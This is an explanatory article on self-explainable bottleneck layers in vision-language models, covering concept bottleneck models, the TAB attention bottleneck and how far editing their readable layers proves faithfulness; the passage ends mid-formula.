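# Self-explainable bottleneck layers in vision-language models

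## What is a self-explainable bottleneck layer?

A self-explainable bottleneck layer is a small, human-readable layer inside a vision-language model that the model's decision must pass through. It may hold an attention map, a list of scores for named attributes, or a piece of text. By design, later parts of the model receive no other information about the image. Its designers claim that users can read the layer to see why the model made its decision and edit it to correct the output. Researchers have built such layers mostly for narrow tasks, such as identifying bird species, grading knee X-rays and describing changes between two photographs.

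### Two kinds of vision-language model

Vision-language models learn from images and text together. Some of them match images with text, and others write text about an image.

CLIP, from OpenAI, is the standard example of a model that matches images with text. Its image encoder and text encoder each turn their input into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two encoders on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. At each step, they took a batch of N image-text pairs and adjusted both encoders to raise the cosine similarity (how nearly two vectors point the same way) of the N true pairs and lower it for the other N² − N pairings. Their batch size was 32,768, which gives more than a billion pairings per step.

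CLIP needs no fixed list of classes. To turn it into a bird classifier, a user encodes a short phrase naming each species and picks the phrase whose vector is closest to the photograph's. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, CLIP matched the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled photographs that ResNet-50 was trained on. A phrase can also name an attribute, such as "striped chest". The similarity between that phrase and a photograph is then a rough score for the attribute, and several later bottleneck designs start from such scores.

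LLaVA is an early and much-copied example of a model that writes. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) joined CLIP's image encoder to Vicuna, an open language model, with a single trainable matrix. This matrix, the projector, converts image features into vectors like those the language model uses for words. The language model receives these "visual tokens" along with the user's question and produces an answer word by word. The team first trained only the matrix, on 595,000 images with captions, then trained the matrix and the language model together on 158,000 conversations, descriptions and reasoning exercises. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, presents this chain of encoder, projector and language model as a minimal template. Models that answer open-ended questions about any image are general-purpose models, as opposed to models trained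 for a single task.

Most of these systems handle an image as a set of patches. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Vision Transformer, which divides a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels. The network turns each square into a vector, adds a second vector that encodes the square's position, and puts one extra vector, the class token, in front. In every layer that follows, each vector takes in a mixture of all the others, using weights called attention weights. After the last layer, the class token represents the whole image.

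The pretrained network, called the backbone, outputs vectors called the image's features. A final classifier uses these features to predict a class, usually by a weighted sum. In the smallest Vision Transformer that Dosovitskiy and colleagues tested, each vector contains 768 numbers. Nobody has assigned any of these numbers to concepts such as beaks or feathers, so a person can't tell from reading them why the model chose one species over another.

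### Explaining a finished model

The usual approach is to leave the model unchanged and explain its output afterwards. For images, the explanation is usually a heatmap, or saliency map, which colours each part of the picture by its supposed influence on the output. Some methods compute this influence from gradients, others from attention weights. The small Vision Transformer has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, so a tool that uses its attention weights needs a rule for merging 144 maps into one heatmap.

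*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities of explanations that people easily confuse. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately shows what the model based its decision on. A heatmap that highlights the bird in a photograph is plausible, but it is unfaithful if the model used the water behind the bird. The paper gives the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome here, because the judge will believe it and act on it.

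An explanation can also be faithful without being right about the world. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by Camburu in which faithfulness depends only on how the model reached its decision, not on whether the stated grounds would be good ones for the task. A faithful explanation of a decision made on bad grounds therefore gives those bad grounds.

Heatmaps have a mixed record on faithfulness. In an example from *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same on the same photograph. A heatmap cannot explain a model it does not depend on, and *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) tests for this dependence more systematically. It compares a trained network's heatmaps with those of an untrained network with random weights, and with those of a network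 trained on shuffled labels. Some widely used methods gave results that depended on neither the weights nor the training data, and some of their heatmaps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes part of this result. Guided backpropagation, which had done poorly in the original tests, passed on purpose-built images with several objects, only one of which determined the label.

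More recently, *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) audited heatmaps from medical models, including vision-language models, with three tests: overlap with the marked location of a finding, agreement with outlines drawn by radiologists, and the effect of covering each of 256 patches in turn. Ordinary chest X-ray classifiers passed all three, which shows that the tests can be passed, but every vision-language model failed at least one. Only the covering test bears on faithfulness in the strict sense, because a faithful heatmap should miss the radiologists' outline if the model relies on the wrong part of the X-ray.

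*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* argues from such failures that people should use models that are interpretable in themselves for high-stakes decisions. Bottleneck layers are an attempt to build such models. Jacovi and Goldberg accept this goal, but they treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that researchers must verify with the same tests they apply to after-the-fact explanations. They point out that researchers once considered attention weights inherently interpretable, until experiments cast doubt on this.

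### The concept bottleneck model

The best-studied design puts a list of named attributes between the image and the decision. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, define it by the formula

y = f(g(x)).

Here x is the image, g is a network that turns it into k concept scores, and f is a final classifier that turns the scores into the prediction y. A concept score measures how strongly the model detects a named attribute, such as "striped chest", in the image. Since f takes only g(x) as input, the image affects the prediction only through the scores.

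Researchers had built models of this form for faces and animals by 2009, before the name existed, but dropped them as networks that predicted labels directly from images became more accurate. Koh and colleagues revived the idea by resizing one layer of an ordinary network to have one unit per concept, and adding a penalty during training whenever a unit's output differed from the human label for its concept. They tested this on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 yes-or-no attributes, and on about 36,000 knee X-rays with 10 clinical features such as bone spurs and narrowed joint space.

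There are three ways to train such a model. In independent training, g learns to predict concepts from images, while f learns to predict the class from the human concept labels. In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns from the scores that g produces. In joint training, both learn at once, and the training minimises the sum

task error + λ × concept error.

λ sets how much weight the concepts get. With λ near zero, the result is an ordinary model whose units need not correspond to any concept, and with a very large λ it approaches the sequential model. Koh and colleagues measured the following errors.

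| Training | What f learns from | Wrong bird species | Error in X-ray grade (0–3 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Human concept labels | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | Scores from a finished g | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint | Scores from g while g is still learning | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary model without concepts | – | 17.5% | 0.441 |

The bottleneck did not reduce performance on the X-rays, but it lowered accuracy on the birds by more than six percentage points. Joint training recovered most of that loss because it can shift the concept scores towards whatever helps to name the species, though this can also move them away from what people mean by the concepts. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025), independent training keeps the scores closest to those meanings, but f learns from clean labels and then has to work with noisy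 predicted scores. Sequential training removes that mismatch.

Koh and colleagues also compared their bottleneck models with probes, which are small classifiers added after the fact to predict a concept from the internal features of an ordinary model. On the birds, probes got 9 percent of the attributes wrong, against 3 percent for the bottleneck models. Even an accurate probe shows only that the features contain the information. It offers no clear way to change one concept alone and test whether the prediction depends on it.

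### A worked example

Suppose a model uses three concepts to choose between two bird species. Here are the bottleneck layer's values for one photograph and the final classifier's weights.

| Concept | Score | Weight for species A | Weight for species B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black crown | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Yellow belly | 0.1 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Striped chest | 0.8 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

The classifier multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results:

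- Species A: 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 2.0 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.5
- Species B: 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × (−1.0) + 0.8 × 2.0 = 1.95

Species B wins, and the arithmetic explains why. The striped chest contributed 1.6 of B's 1.95 points, while the yellow belly, A's most important attribute, was nearly absent. *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) describes reading scores and weights together as the customary form of explanation in such models. This requires a simple final classifier. Koh and colleagues used a weighted sum for the birds but a small three-layer network for the X-rays, where a user can read the scores but can't read off how much each one counted.

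Now a user looks at the photograph and sees that the bird plainly has a yellow belly. The user sets that score to 1.0, and the classifier runs again:

- Species A: 0.9 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 2.0 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 3.3
- Species B: 0.9 × 0.5 + 1.0 × (−1.0) + 0.8 × 2.0 = 1.05

Species A scores much higher. Any belly score above 0.25 would have reversed the result, so the user did not have to be exact.

This change is an intervention, which replaces a value for one image and reruns everything after that value. The model may still make the same mistake on the next photograph of a yellow-bellied bird. Changing how it treats all later images requires a model edit, such as adjusting a weight or adding a concept to the list.

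The original explanation was wrong about the bird but faithful to the model, which did choose B partly because its belly score was low. An intervention also doesn't show what causes what in nature. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may accompany arthritis without causing it. Correcting a model's score for swelling can still improve its diagnosis, because the score is evidence for the arthritis grade.

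### Attention weights, concept scores and text

Concept scores are one of three kinds of readable content that researchers have put into a bottleneck layer. They show which attributes the model detected in an image, but a plain list of scores does not show where it detected them.

An attention bottleneck has one readable weight for each image patch. *TAB* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) builds one into a model that describes the difference between two photographs. It replaces the image encoder's last multi-head attention layer with a single-head layer, and removes the connection that would have let features skip it. If all the patch weights are zero, no visual information reaches the language model, and the output falls back to "there is no change". In one example, setting the original model's attention values to zero left the caption unchanged, so the map of those values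 did not explain the caption. An attention bottleneck shows which patches the information came from but not what it was, because the patch vectors that the weights multiply are still long lists of unlabelled numbers. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues note that their layer and a concept layer could work together in one model.

A language bottleneck consists of text, and the model predicts the output from that text alone. In *Semantic bottleneck for computer vision tasks*, Bucher, Herbin and Jurie (2018) replaced each image with an automatically written caption and a short series of questions and answers about it. Their system performed about 5 percent worse than one that used image features at listing the objects in a picture, and about 10 percent better at searching for similar pictures. Text can express attributes and relations that nobody listed beforehand, but it can also be vague, and its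 influence on the output can no longer be calculated with three multiplications and a sum.

### What "auditable" and "editable" require

Designers claim that bottleneck layers are auditable and editable, and these two claims need different evidence. A layer is auditable if a person who reads it learns what the decision was based on. It is editable if a person can correct the output by changing the layer. Each claim breaks down into three tests.

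To be auditable, the layer has to be readable in practice. Three concepts are easy to take in, but the 112 in Koh and colleagues' bird model are not. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) limited their models to six concepts because earlier research suggested that people find long lists impractical.

Each score in the bottleneck must also measure the concept it is named after. A score labelled "yellow belly" should depend only on whether the image shows a yellow belly. Researchers can compare the scores with human labels, but average agreement is not enough, because an accurate score may still contain leakage, which is information that helps the prediction but is not part of the named concept. Checking this matters most when the concept labels come from another model instead of from people, as they do in most of the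 designs that Debole and colleagues examine.

The last requirement for an auditable layer is that no information from the image reaches the output without passing through it. Designers sometimes want to add a direct path from the image to the output, because the list of concepts is incomplete and the extra path raises accuracy. If such a path added 3.0 points to species B in the example above, B would still win by 4.05 to 3.3 after the user's correction, and the visible scores would not show why. Koh and colleagues warn that a direct path rules out clean interventions, since it may carry information about the concept the user has just changed.

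A layer is editable only if changing it can affect the output. Many models that predict concepts don't meet this requirement. If a network predicts concepts and the class separately from shared features, its list of concepts may be accurate, but editing the list won't change the predicted class.

When a wrong concept value is replaced with the right one, the output must move in the expected direction. Over many images, these corrections should make the model more accurate. Koh and colleagues found that they usually did, although they slightly increased the error in one jointly trained X-ray model with a small λ. A layer can pass this test for some concepts and fail it for others, so results for individual concepts matter as well as averages.

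Finally, a real user has to notice that a score is wrong, know the right value and find the correction worth the effort. Koh and colleagues simulated their users by taking the correct values from the dataset, and they call their bird results optimistic because real experts make mistakes. Bogani and colleagues describe the evidence on real users as very limited.

Evidence that a layer helps users cannot replace the tests of auditability. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would do better with this system because they would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, but every explanation would be false. They also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing, since a determined critic can find a counterexample to almost any method. It is more useful to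 measure how faithful a layer is on particular tasks and images.

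## How does an attention bottleneck show and change where a model looks?

A user can display the patch weights of an attention bottleneck as a heatmap, or overwrite them and run the rest of the model again. Every Vision Transformer computes attention weights, even without a bottleneck, but overwriting those weights may barely change the output.

### Attention weights, heads and skip connections

An attention layer turns each patch vector into three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update a patch, the layer compares that patch's query with the key of every patch, by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the products. This gives one raw score per patch. A function called softmax converts the raw scores into attention weights, which are all above zero and add up to 1. Raw scores of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The layer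 then multiplies each patch's value by its weight and adds up the results. For all patches at once, the formula is

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d), output = AV.

Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. Each row of A lists how much one vector takes from every vector, including itself. One row belongs to the class token, usually written [CLS]. This token often represents the whole image in later parts of a model, so its row is the obvious one to draw as a heatmap.

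In an ordinary layer, that heatmap can mislead. The layer runs several attention calculations side by side, called heads, and each head has its own queries, keys and values. With 12 heads there are 12 different [CLS] rows, and no single row determines the result. The layer also has a skip connection, which adds its input to its output:

output = x + attention(x).

Skip connections make deep networks easier to train, but they also let information bypass the attention weights. If a user sets all the weights in the last layer to zero, attention(x) is zero and the layer outputs x. Since x has already passed through all the earlier layers and contains detailed information about the image, the model can work almost as before.

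### How TAB closes the way around

The Transformer Attention Bottleneck (TAB), which Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues published at the computer vision conference ICCV in October 2025, changes the last attention layer of a model called CLIP4IDC. Guo, Wang and Laaksonen (2022), in *CLIP4IDC*, adapted CLIP to describe the difference between two similar photographs. They argued that an encoder that handles the photographs separately often fails to capture what changed between them. With TAB in place, the model works as follows:

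1. It cuts each photograph into 49 large or 196 small patches, depending on the version, and adds a class token to each set.
2. Nine layers with 12 heads each process the two photographs separately.
3. Two more layers process both photographs together, so that vectors from one can take in information from the other.
4. The TAB layer reduces each photograph to a single vector.
5. A small language model turns the two vectors into a caption.

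The TAB layer has one head instead of twelve and lacks the first skip connection. It uses co-attention, taking the queries from one photograph and the keys and values from the other. The layer does this in both directions, producing two maps. In each direction, it keeps only the [CLS] row of the attention matrix.

The last change is a gate that multiplies every entry in the row by the total weight on the patches. Softmax weights always sum to 1, so if the row covered only patches, some of them would be highlighted even when the photographs were identical. Keeping the class token in the row allows the weight to fall on that token instead. But the class token's own vector summarises a whole photograph, so without the gate, a row with all its weight on that token would still pass on visual information.

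For a photograph with four patches, each row below lists the class token's weight first, then the patch weights. In the row (0.2; 0.7, 0.1, 0, 0), the patch weights sum to 0.8, and multiplying every entry by 0.8 gives (0.16; 0.56, 0.08, 0, 0). In the row (1; 0, 0, 0, 0), the patch weights sum to 0, so every entry becomes 0 and no image information gets through.

Whenever the gate is partly open, the formula lets some of the class token's vector through, which Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues do not discuss. In the first row above, the class token supplies 0.16 of the 0.80 that remains, or a fifth. If the patches had a total weight of only 0.1, the gated row would give 0.09 to the class token and 0.01 to all the patches together. The heatmap leaves out the class token's entry, so a user would not see this share. The problem disappears when the class token's weight is close to zero, and training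 pushes the weight toward zero for pairs in which something changed.

### Teaching the layer where to look

Training has two stages, as it does for CLIP4IDC. The first uses CLIP's training method, except that each "image" is now a pair of photographs and each text describes the difference between them. In the second stage, the model learns to write the caption word by word. Where the dataset marks the location of the change with a box, Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues add an attention loss:

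L = 1 − (A · G) / (‖A‖ ‖G‖).

Here A is the [CLS] row before the gate, and G is the row it should match. The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two, so the loss is 0 when they point the same way. G has a 1 at the patch that overlaps most with the box and a 0 everywhere else. For an unchanged pair, the 1 goes to the class token. (The printed formula lists only patch weights, but the cosine of an all-zero vector is undefined, so the class token's entry has to be part of the calculation for unchanged pairs.)

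For the row (0.2; 0.7, 0.1, 0, 0), the loss is about 0.05 if the change is in the first patch and 0.86 if it is in the second. If nothing changed, the loss is 0.73.

Because this loss trains the layer to put its weight inside human-drawn boxes, the layer will produce plausible maps. Only changing the weights and watching the output can show whether those maps are also faithful.

### Captions

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues used three datasets. CLEVR-Change has about 80,000 pairs of computer-generated scenes in which one object changes colour or material, moves, appears or disappears. OpenImages-I has about 2.6 million pairs of real photographs in which one object appears or disappears. Both datasets also include pairs with no change, and both mark changes with boxes. Spot-the-Diff has about 13,000 pairs of frames from surveillance cameras, most of which contain several changes. The researchers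 could not use the attention loss on Spot-the-Diff because it has no boxes.

A bottleneck could make captions worse, because less information reaches the language model. The table gives the team's results on BERTScore, which measures how close a caption's meaning is to that of a human or template caption. The Spot-the-Diff values for CLIP4IDC are calculated from the differences the team reports.

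| Dataset | Patches per photograph | CLIP4IDC | With TAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-Change | 49 | 74.3 | 73.7 |
| CLEVR-Change | 196 | 74.2 | 75.8 |
| OpenImages-I | 49 | 92.4 | 93.8 |
| OpenImages-I | 196 | 95.1 | 96.6 |
| Spot-the-Diff | 49 | 29.4 | 22.6 |
| Spot-the-Diff | 196 | 23.0 | 28.3 |

TAB improved the captions on all three datasets with small patches but made them worse on two with large patches. The team claims in the paper's introduction that models with TAB "consistently" do better, but these results more closely fit the abstract, which describes models with and without TAB as similar. On Spot-the-Diff, CLIP4IDC without a bottleneck still has the best result. The team suggests that TAB performs poorly there with large patches because many of the changes are small and the layer has no boxes to learn from.

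Most of TAB's improvement over CLIP4IDC on OpenImages-I did not depend on the boxes. With small patches and no attention loss, TAB scored 96.2, compared with 96.6 with the loss and 95.1 for CLIP4IDC. Every model scores high on this dataset, partly because its captions follow a few templates, such as "the … has appeared" and "the … is missing".

### Finding the change

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues also measured whether the heatmaps locate the change. They removed all weights below a threshold, chosen on separate validation images, and drew boxes around the remaining weights. A map is correct for a changed pair if any of these boxes overlaps the true box, and for an unchanged pair if no weights remain. The criterion for changed pairs is lenient, since a box that overlaps only the edge of the true box counts as correct.

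The way a program draws the map matters a great deal here. CLIP4IDC's own drawing method smooths the weights when it enlarges them to the size of the photograph, which always leaves at least one bright spot. On CLEVR-Change, it scored 0 percent on unchanged pairs with this method. When the team drew each patch as a plain square and applied the threshold, the same model with the same weights scored 96 percent. They used the better method for both models in their comparison. These are the results with 196 patches:

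| Dataset | Model | Changed pairs | Unchanged pairs | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-Change | CLIP4IDC | 77.37% | 91.56% | 84.47% |
| CLEVR-Change | TAB | 94.00% | 99.50% | 96.75% |
| OpenImages-I | CLIP4IDC | 6.12% | 99.85% | 52.98% |
| OpenImages-I | TAB without attention loss | 32.24% | 91.23% | 61.73% |
| OpenImages-I | TAB | 98.40% | 99.98% | 99.19% |

On OpenImages-I, most of the improvement comes from the attention loss. The single-head design raised the score on changed pairs from 6 to 32 percent, and adding the attention loss, which trains on the boxes, raised it to 98 percent. The team lists this dependence among TAB's limitations. On Spot-the-Diff, where TAB had to learn without boxes, its maps pointed to a change in 53.5 percent of the changed pairs, against 49.55 percent for CLIP4IDC.

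Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues then tested the maps of models trained on OpenImages-I, where each pair has at most one change, on Spot-the-Diff without further training. They added 1,000 unchanged pairs to the Spot-the-Diff test set. They report a mean score of 87.95 percent for TAB and 43.75 percent for CLIP4IDC. Almost all of this difference came from the unchanged pairs, on which TAB scored 100 percent and CLIP4IDC 12.6 percent. On the changed pairs, TAB scored 75.9 percent and CLIP4IDC 74.9 percent.

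The unchanged pairs were also easy. Each consisted of two identical images, so a pixel-by-pixel comparison would have scored 100 percent too. Frames from real surveillance cameras differ in light and noise even when nothing of interest has happened, and this test gives little evidence of how TAB would handle them. The comparison with CLIP4IDC also seems to mix patch sizes, since the OpenImages-I scores printed beside the new ones match the 49-patch version of CLIP4IDC and the 196-patch version of TAB.

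CYWS, a system built only to detect changes, found 99.92 percent of the changed pairs in the same test. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues attribute TAB's lower score to softmax, which divides a fixed total of attention weight. When a pair has several changes, each gets a smaller share, and some shares can fall below the threshold. A faint patch in such a map may therefore mean only that the model found other changes too.

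### Editing the map

The team ran two experiments to test whether the weights affect the caption. In the first, they closed the gate for every pair by setting all patch weights to 0 and the class token's weight to 1. In the second, they replaced the map with the correct one, the same G they had used in training, only for pairs with a wrong caption. They measured how often the caption was right about whether something had changed and, on OpenImages-I, how often it named the right object.

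As a control, they also ran both edits on CLIP4IDC. To make the comparison fair, they first trained its 12 heads with the same attention loss. Each cell shows the accuracy before and after the edit.

| Model and dataset | Edit | Changed pairs | Unchanged pairs | Object name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAB, OpenImages-I | Zero | 99.93 → 0% | 100 → 100% | 88.92 → 0% |
| TAB, OpenImages-I | Correct | 99.93 → 100% | 100 → 100% | 88.92 → 91.49% |
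| TAB without attention loss, OpenImages-I | Zero | 97.62 → 0% | 100 → 100% | 86.86 → 0% |
| TAB without attention loss, OpenImages-I | Correct | 97.62 → 99.83% | 100 → 100% | 86.86 → 91.24% |
| TAB, CLEVR-Change | Zero | 94.30 → 0% | 99.42 → 100% | – |
| TAB, CLEVR-Change | Correct | 94.30 → 100% | 99.42 → 100% | – |
| CLIP4IDC, OpenImages-I | Zero | 99.97 → 99.97% | 100 → 100% | 89.78 → 89.76% |
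| CLIP4IDC, OpenImages-I | Correct | 99.97 → 99.97% | 100 → 100% | 89.78 → 89.80% |
| CLIP4IDC, CLEVR-Change | Zero | 95.00 → 95.00% | 99.17 → 99.17% | – |
| CLIP4IDC, CLEVR-Change | Correct | 95.00 → 95.00% | 99.17 → 99.17% | – |

TAB produced a "no change" caption every time its attention was set to zero. CLIP4IDC's captions barely changed with either edit, even though its heads had learned from the same boxes. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues suspect that information bypasses CLIP4IDC's attention weights, and the skip connection is an obvious route.

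Before any editing, the control (CLIP4IDC with the attention loss but no bottleneck) named the right object more often than TAB did (89.78 against 88.92 percent). It was also slightly better at recognising changed pairs on both datasets. Someone who never edits the map would therefore get marginally more accurate captions from the model without the bottleneck.

### How much the edits prove

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues conclude that the weights and the captions have a strong causal link. Some rows of the table support this better than others. The following assessment is this report's own analysis of the design and the numbers.

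When every entry in the gated row is zero, the layer outputs the same vector for every pair of photographs, so the language model gets the same input each time and has no basis for writing different captions. This result follows from the architecture, so the experiment mainly confirms that the team built the layer correctly and left no other path from the photographs to the language model. The architecture doesn't determine the wording of the constant caption. It became "no change" because the model saw many unchanged pairs in training and learned to close the gate for them. The variant without the attention loss did the same, so it must have learned this from the captions alone.

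The rise from 94.30 to 100 percent on changed pairs in CLEVR-Change is also weak evidence. It shows that the language model responds to the gate, but a correct map has weight on a patch if something changed and on the class token if nothing did. A user who knows enough to make the edit therefore doesn't need the model's caption to tell them whether something changed.

The object names are more informative, because the map shows where the change is but not what the object is called. After the correction, the name has to come from the vector of the chosen patch. Accuracy rose from 88.92 to 91.49 percent, so moving the weight to the right place gave the language model better information in some cases.

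Editing the attention map to make it perfect reduced the share of wrong names from 11.08 percent to 8.51 percent, correcting 23 percent of the errors. In the remaining cases, the model drew on the right patch and still got the name wrong. The fault must lie in the patch's vector or in the language model, and a user cannot read or edit either one through the map.

Correction had a larger effect without the attention loss. Accuracy rose from 86.86 to 91.24 percent, a gain of 4.38 points that eliminated a third of the errors. The table caption in the preprint gives the gain as 2.32 points, which is the difference between 91.24 and 88.92. This suggests that the team mistakenly subtracted the other model's starting accuracy. The correct figure supports their argument better because it shows that the layer responds to edits even without training on boxes. The larger effect also makes sense, since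 a model whose maps are often wrong has more to gain from a correct one.

Both gains depend on editing only the pairs with a wrong caption, so the edits could not have lowered accuracy. In practice, a user has to find the mistakes first and may mistakenly edit pairs whose captions were right. Neither experiment moves the attention weight to a different object in the photograph to see whether the caption then names that object. This would be a harder test of the causal claim because the edit would push the model towards a specific wrong answer.

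The control shows that overwriting the attention weights in one layer of CLIP4IDC does almost nothing, but it doesn't show that ordinary attention heads have no influence on a model's output. *V-SEAM* (2025) identifies the heads that matter most for a type of question, then rescales their outputs. The edited models answered more questions correctly than the originals. They included LLaVA, the general-purpose model to which Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues suggest adding TAB next. Rescaling a head's output is different from changing its attention weights, and it gives the user no map to correct, but it does change the answers of a model with many heads and all its skip connections.

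The claim that TAB is the first architecture that lets users debug a model by editing its attention is also too broad. *Embedding Human Knowledge into Deep Neural Network via Attention Map* (2019) describes an image classifier, ABN, whose result changes when a person edits its attention map. People also edited the maps of training images that ABN had misclassified, and further training taught the network to produce maps like the edited ones. Unlike these lasting corrections, TAB's edits affect only the pair of photographs the user is viewing. TAB may still be the first design of this kind for models that write text.

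### Does a patch's weight stand for its pixels?

A bright square on TAB's heatmap does not guarantee that the model used what is visible in that square. TAB's attention weights multiply patch vectors that have already passed through eleven attention layers, nine within each photograph and two across both. The vector for the top left corner may therefore hold information about an object in the bottom right. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2025) describes this mixing of information across the whole image as one of the main obstacles to interpreting transformers.

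The results on OpenImages-I suggest that this happens. Without the attention loss, TAB's map pointed to the change in only 32 percent of the changed pairs, yet the captions named the right object in 87 percent. In many cases, the language model seems to have got information about the object from vectors for other parts of the photographs, or from the class token. The scoring may explain some of the gap, because these maps often highlight the object only in the photograph that contains it, and the threshold removes weak weights that may still carry information. But the gap is large, which is a reason to read the map as showing which vectors the model used, not necessarily which parts of the picture.

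The attention loss aligns the map with the boxes, but each patch still contains information mixed in from other patches. A model could satisfy the loss by gathering information from all over the photograph into the patch where the change is. The heatmap would then match the boxes but would not show much of what the caption was based on.

A direct test would change the pixels and leave the weights alone. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) reports such a test for another vision-language model on V* Bench, a set of questions about details in images. With the full images, the model answered 83.8 percent of the questions correctly. Covering randomly chosen regions lowered this to 77.7 percent, and covering the same number of regions that the attention map marked as most important lowered it to 36.5 percent. The marked regions were clearly necessary for many of the answers, but testing whether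 they were sufficient would require covering everything outside them. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues report no test of this kind for TAB, so the link between a patch's weight and its pixels remains unmeasured.

The bottleneck can also go at the start of the network, before information mixes between patches. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) does this with an image classifier called iFAM. The first stage processes the whole image and selects some of the patches. The second stage starts again from the image and classifies it with all attention to and from the other patches blocked, so their pixels cannot reach it through the vectors of the selected patches. However, because the first stage uses the whole image to select patches, the selection itself can carry information about the rest of the image.

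This design gives a firmer guarantee than TAB's, but the model must select the relevant parts of the image before the second stage. A caption about a difference often depends on context. For example, a strict mask around the block in "the small block behind the green cylinder" would hide the cylinder.

Other designs limit mixing without banning it. Jeanneret and colleagues redesign the transformer so that each patch's influence is easier to separate from that of the others. *Transformers as Communication Systems* adds a penalty for every piece of information that attention passes between patches, which makes the amount of mixing measurable. Raising or lowering this penalty produces models that range from processing every patch independently to using unrestricted attention. If a layer like TAB were placed on top of a model with little mixing, its weights would be more informative about the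 pixels underneath, though the model might lose some of the context needed for good captions.

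## How is a concept layer built from a vision-language model?

The first concept bottleneck models learned from human labels for every concept in every training image. *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) notes that this requires N × c labels for N images and c concepts. Koh and colleagues used CUB, a collection of bird photographs with about 3.7 million human labels covering 312 attributes, and kept 112 of those attributes. A later model uses 4,505 concepts for ImageNet, which would require almost 6 billion human labels for the training images.

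Since 2022, researchers have replaced most of this work with surrogate labels, which are concept labels produced by another model. Their designs differ in who or what chooses the concepts, what the concept scores are trained on, and what the user reads at the end.

### CLIP similarity as a concept score

CLIP can score a concept without any concept labels. The score for an image x and a phrase t is the cosine similarity of their vectors:

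score(x, t) = (I(x) · T(t)) / (‖I(x)‖ ‖T(t)‖).

I is the image encoder, T is the text encoder, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. Real CLIP vectors contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses three. A photograph has the vector (3, 4, 0), with length 5, and "striped chest" has the vector (2, 1, 2), with length 3. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products gives 6 + 4 + 0 = 10. Dividing by the product of the lengths gives a score of 10 / (5 × 3) = 0.67. If "yellow belly" has the vector (2, −1, 2), also with length 3, the sum is 2 and the score is 0.13.

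With the real encoders, even a good match can score far below 1. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a concept layer for chest X-rays that uses a medical version of CLIP and drops a concept only if its highest score on any training image is under 0.2. A score is informative when compared with other images' scores for the same phrase, but a score of 0.25 doesn't mean a 25 percent chance that the concept is present. The X-ray model gets its yes-or-no labels by sorting each concept's scores into a high group and a low group.

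### Concept directions in a frozen backbone

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, added a concept layer to networks that had already finished training. They freeze the backbone and look for a direction in its features that corresponds to each concept. For "stripes", they collect 50 images with stripes and 50 without, run them through the backbone, and fit a flat boundary between the two groups of feature vectors. The vector c at right angles to this boundary represents the concept. A new image with features f(x) then gets the score

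f(x) · c / ‖c‖².

A domain expert can choose the concepts, and the example images can come from a different dataset, so the task's own training images don't need concept labels. On CUB, an ordinary concept bottleneck model needed 20 times as many concept labels to reach similar accuracy.

If the backbone is CLIP's image encoder, the method doesn't need example images either. The text vector for "stripes" replaces c, and the concepts come from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts, such as "cats have whiskers". Yuksekgonul and colleagues found CLIP good at common visual concepts such as "red" and "thorns" but less reliable for specialist ones such as "blue-whitish veil", a sign of melanoma.

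The final classifier is a weighted sum of concept scores, and a penalty pushes most of the weights to zero. A user can see which concepts affect each class. In the team's model for CIFAR-100, a dataset of tiny photographs in 100 classes, "flower", "thorns" and "red" count towards "rose".

The abstract claims that any network can become such a model "without sacrificing model performance". This holds only for a hybrid version, which adds a second classifier r that works directly on the backbone's features:

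prediction = g(concept scores) + r(f(x)).

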